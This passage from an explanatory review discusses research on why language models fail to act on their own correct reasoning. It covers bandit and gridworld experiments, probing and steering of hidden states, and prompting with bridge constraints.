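where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is how many of them were on that button. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term favours buttons with few presses, and an untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button before it repeats one.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write down the rule, work out the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. The share of correct reasoning is 87% in the paper's main text, 89% in its appendix and 90% when the published breakdown is added up. Based on the breakdown, the model pressed the right button in only 24% of the cases with correct reasoning. In 64% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already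 tried, which the paper calls the greedy choice.

In one example, the model had pressed the blue button four times and the green button seven times. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity, and wrote that it would explore the untried buttons later. It then listed green as having the highest score, even though the untried buttons scored higher.

The researchers counted a greedy choice as right once the player had tried every button, because the greedy choice and the right choice are then the same. Every greedy error therefore happened while at least one button was untried. At those moments, the model only had to press an untried button, which takes no calculation, so the errors were failures of choice rather than skill. The errors behind the 64% are also not independent, because a model that never tries the last button makes another error with almost every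 press. In a later version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) extended the games to 100 presses in a related test, and the model still stopped trying new buttons early.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of moves that followed their own written reasoning. Both models lost less reward to poor choices. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for trying a new button raised the share further, from 50% to 70%.

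When the 2B model went through this training without reasoning, it did only about as well as the untrained model did with reasoning. But when the model was trained to imitate UCB's moves, it nearly matched UCB whether or not the examples included reasoning. A model can learn to act on a rule without writing it out if it is trained directly on the right actions.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the untrained 27B model but trained the two smaller ones. They do not report how often the trained models acted on correct reasoning. The trained models explored more, as we would expect if the gap had narrowed, but they could also have learned to try more buttons regardless of their reasoning.

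### Splitting a bad move into two parts

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures the gap before and after reasoning in the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The prompt showed the whole map before each of the 3,194 moves. For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose a move without reasoning.

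They estimated what the model believed by training probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these gave a probability for each possible state of the game. They inferred the model's preferences from its choices, by giving each state a value that made the moves as predictable as possible under the formula

probability of a move = *e*^(value of the state it leads to) / sum of the same term over all four moves

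The researchers could use beliefs and values to calculate regret, which is how much value a move loses compared with the best move in each state. Suppose the probes assign equal probability to the model being on square A or square B, and only two moves are possible.

| Move | Value if on A | Value if on B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If the model moves left, it scores on average one point less than if it moves right, the best move given its belief. This point is the belief-action part of the regret. A model that knew its square would move left on A and right on B, averaging 5 points, two more than always moving right. Those two points are the information part, lost because the model doesn't know its square. The total regret from moving left is 3 points.

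The table gives the paper's averages for the real moves. Higher uncertainty means the decoded belief is spread more evenly over the possible states.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action part | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Information part | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the belief-action part of the regret shrank by 43%, but the information part grew, so total regret fell by only 15%. The probes also identified the model's exact square in only 13.1% of cases, down from 34.8%. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

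The model may still have been tracking its position when the decoded belief was blurred, because the map was still in the prompt. The later hidden states came from the last three tokens of the trace, where the model may represent its chosen move more clearly than its location. In a separate check of 15 positions, the model's statements about which neighbouring squares were walls were all correct, while the probes made mistakes.

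### Can we trust the inferred values?

The belief-action part is only as reliable as the values it is based on. On states left out of the fitting, the values predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning and 29.2% of those made without reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time.

The method can't distinguish an inconsistent model from a poor estimate of its preferences. Suppose the model always moves left because it prefers to stay near the key, but the fitted values wrongly rank the door higher. Every step left would then count as a failure to act on its beliefs, even though the model was consistent. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, each to the same moves it was later used to judge. The fit was closer for the moves made after reasoning, which could by itself account for some of the drop from 0.467 to 0.268. The two sets also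 may not share a scale, and doubling every value would double the regret without changing any moves.

The researchers repeated the analysis with different settings for how strictly moves follow values, and the belief-action part fell under every setting. This makes the direction of the result more credible but doesn't address the poor fit. In another check, on a map with four rooms, values fitted to the model's own moves predicted 45.4% of them, while values fitted to the best possible moves predicted 96.0% of those. The hidden states could therefore support accurate values, but the model's own choices don't follow a simple ranking of states. This could be a real gap between knowing and doing, or the model's choices may depend on something that the formula leaves out.

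The paper has more direct evidence from three moves where the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly said the way was blocked. This evidence doesn't rely on inferred values, but the researchers picked the three cases from a set of failures, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

### Changing the words and changing the states

The same study tracked how a decision forms by interrupting the trace at many points and forcing a move. On average, the move the model finally made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. In half of the decisions, the preferred move was settled before the trace was 49% complete. By this measure, much of the remaining text didn't change the outcome. The model seldom changed its preference because it had corrected a mistake about the map. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change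 in whether its statements about its surroundings were right.

The researchers then edited the reasoning at 201 points, adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and still switched 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

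Editing hidden states had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a different move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random direction. Replacing the full hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The comparison favours the text, because the added sentence named the move outright and every later layer could process it, whereas the edits affected only a few tokens at one layer. Stronger edits might have done better, so these results don't rule out that hidden states control the move.

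Written reasoning can cause failures to comply as well as prevent them. When the researchers paired a map with reasoning from a different position, the model gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning produced the intended move in just 1% of cases.

### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

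If a model reaches the right answer while reasoning, researchers may be able to copy the useful hidden state into a run without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested this on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and tracking objects as they change places. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. The researchers copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into the end of the direct prompt. The copied state led to the right answer 17% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

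For each question, they then averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. Before the model answered, they turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Direct answer with the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
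| Direct answer with the task's average direction | 46 | 50 |
| Direct answer with the average failed state | 9 | 16 |

The large apparent improvement on reasoning in the third row depended on the correct answers, which the researchers used to build each direction. They tried many states per question and kept those that gave the right result. On a yes-or-no question, this could simply select states that push the model towards "yes" when "yes" is correct. A fairer comparison would let the model write many traces and count a success if any ended correctly. The average direction for a task brought no gain, so the method didn't find a general signal for reasoning well that would help with a new question.

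The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss, because a push towards one of two options can't produce a number. Llama almost never solved the multi-step problems when it answered directly. With the added direction, it wrote four short lines of working on one of them and got the correct answer, 48, although its full reasoning had ended in 80. A chain of reasoning can therefore contain useful information even when its final answer is wrong. But the intervention corrected the arithmetic by making the model show its working, which broke the prompt's instruction to give only the answer.

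### Giving the model a way to reconcile its constraints

Reasoning often fails to help because the model can identify each constraint but has no strategy for meeting them together. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a strategy to the prompt. If a user asks for a text that is comprehensive but under 200 words, a "bridge constraint" might be to use sections with bullet points for the key details.

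To find out where a bridge is needed, their method splits the request into constraints and has the model write 11 drafts. It then measures how much worse the drafts do on one constraint when they meet another:

cost = (usual score − score when the other constraint is met) / usual score

Suppose drafts are detailed enough 60% of the time, but only 30% when they stay under the word limit. The relative drop is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. A drop above 0.3 counts as a conflict, and the model writes a bridge to reconcile the two constraints. It also writes bridges for constraints that barely affect each other, because Zhao and colleagues think models may overlook a requirement that seems unconnected to the rest. To limit the number of bridges, the method considers only a set of links between constraints with the smallest total drop.

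Zhao and colleagues report 39% fewer violations than with the plain prompt and 27.7% fewer than with a request to reason step by step. If both figures refer to the same tests, step-by-step reasoning alone reduced violations by about 16%. The 39% is a relative reduction, so a model that broke 20% of its constraints with the plain prompt would still break about 12%.

The method uses far more computation than a single answer, and choosing the best of the 11 drafts might bring a similar gain. Its estimates are also rough, because if only five drafts meet the word limit, a single draft can change the second score by 20 percentage points. Still, the bridges improved compliance despite lengthening the prompt, whereas longer lists of constraints usually reduce it. A concrete strategy evidently helps a model more than another reminder of the rule.

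### When is written reasoning the better intervention?

Reasoning works best when the model can work out the difficult part before it begins the answer. For the France question, it can find "the city on the Seine", check the phrase and copy it into the answer. A user can read and correct this plan without access to the model's hidden states. The same method works for any instruction the model can put into practice, whereas a steering vector works only for the behaviour it was made for.

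Reasoning before answering may not be enough to enforce a ban on commas, because the model has to obey the ban at every token of the answer, and a sentence about commas in the reasoning trace may have little influence by the third paragraph. Drafting the whole answer in the trace would help only if the model could find the commas and copy the corrected draft exactly. A trained steering vector or an output filter probably suits such fixed rules better.

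More reasoning also helps little when the model already has the right plan but follows a habit instead. In the bandit task, Gemma had already written that the untried buttons had infinite scores, so another paragraph about the rule would have added nothing new. When Schmied and colleagues had every button pressed once at the start of the game, the 27B model nearly matched UCB. Longer reasoning may even hurt performance, as the car-wash study reported, though its comparison was unreliable.

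The reasoning trace can help a developer choose a remedy. If the trace contains no workable answer, the model may need a better strategy, such as a bridge constraint, or a tool that counts for it. If the trace contains a compliant answer but the model gives a different one, the developer should check the output against the rule and reject violations, or train the model to carry out its plan.
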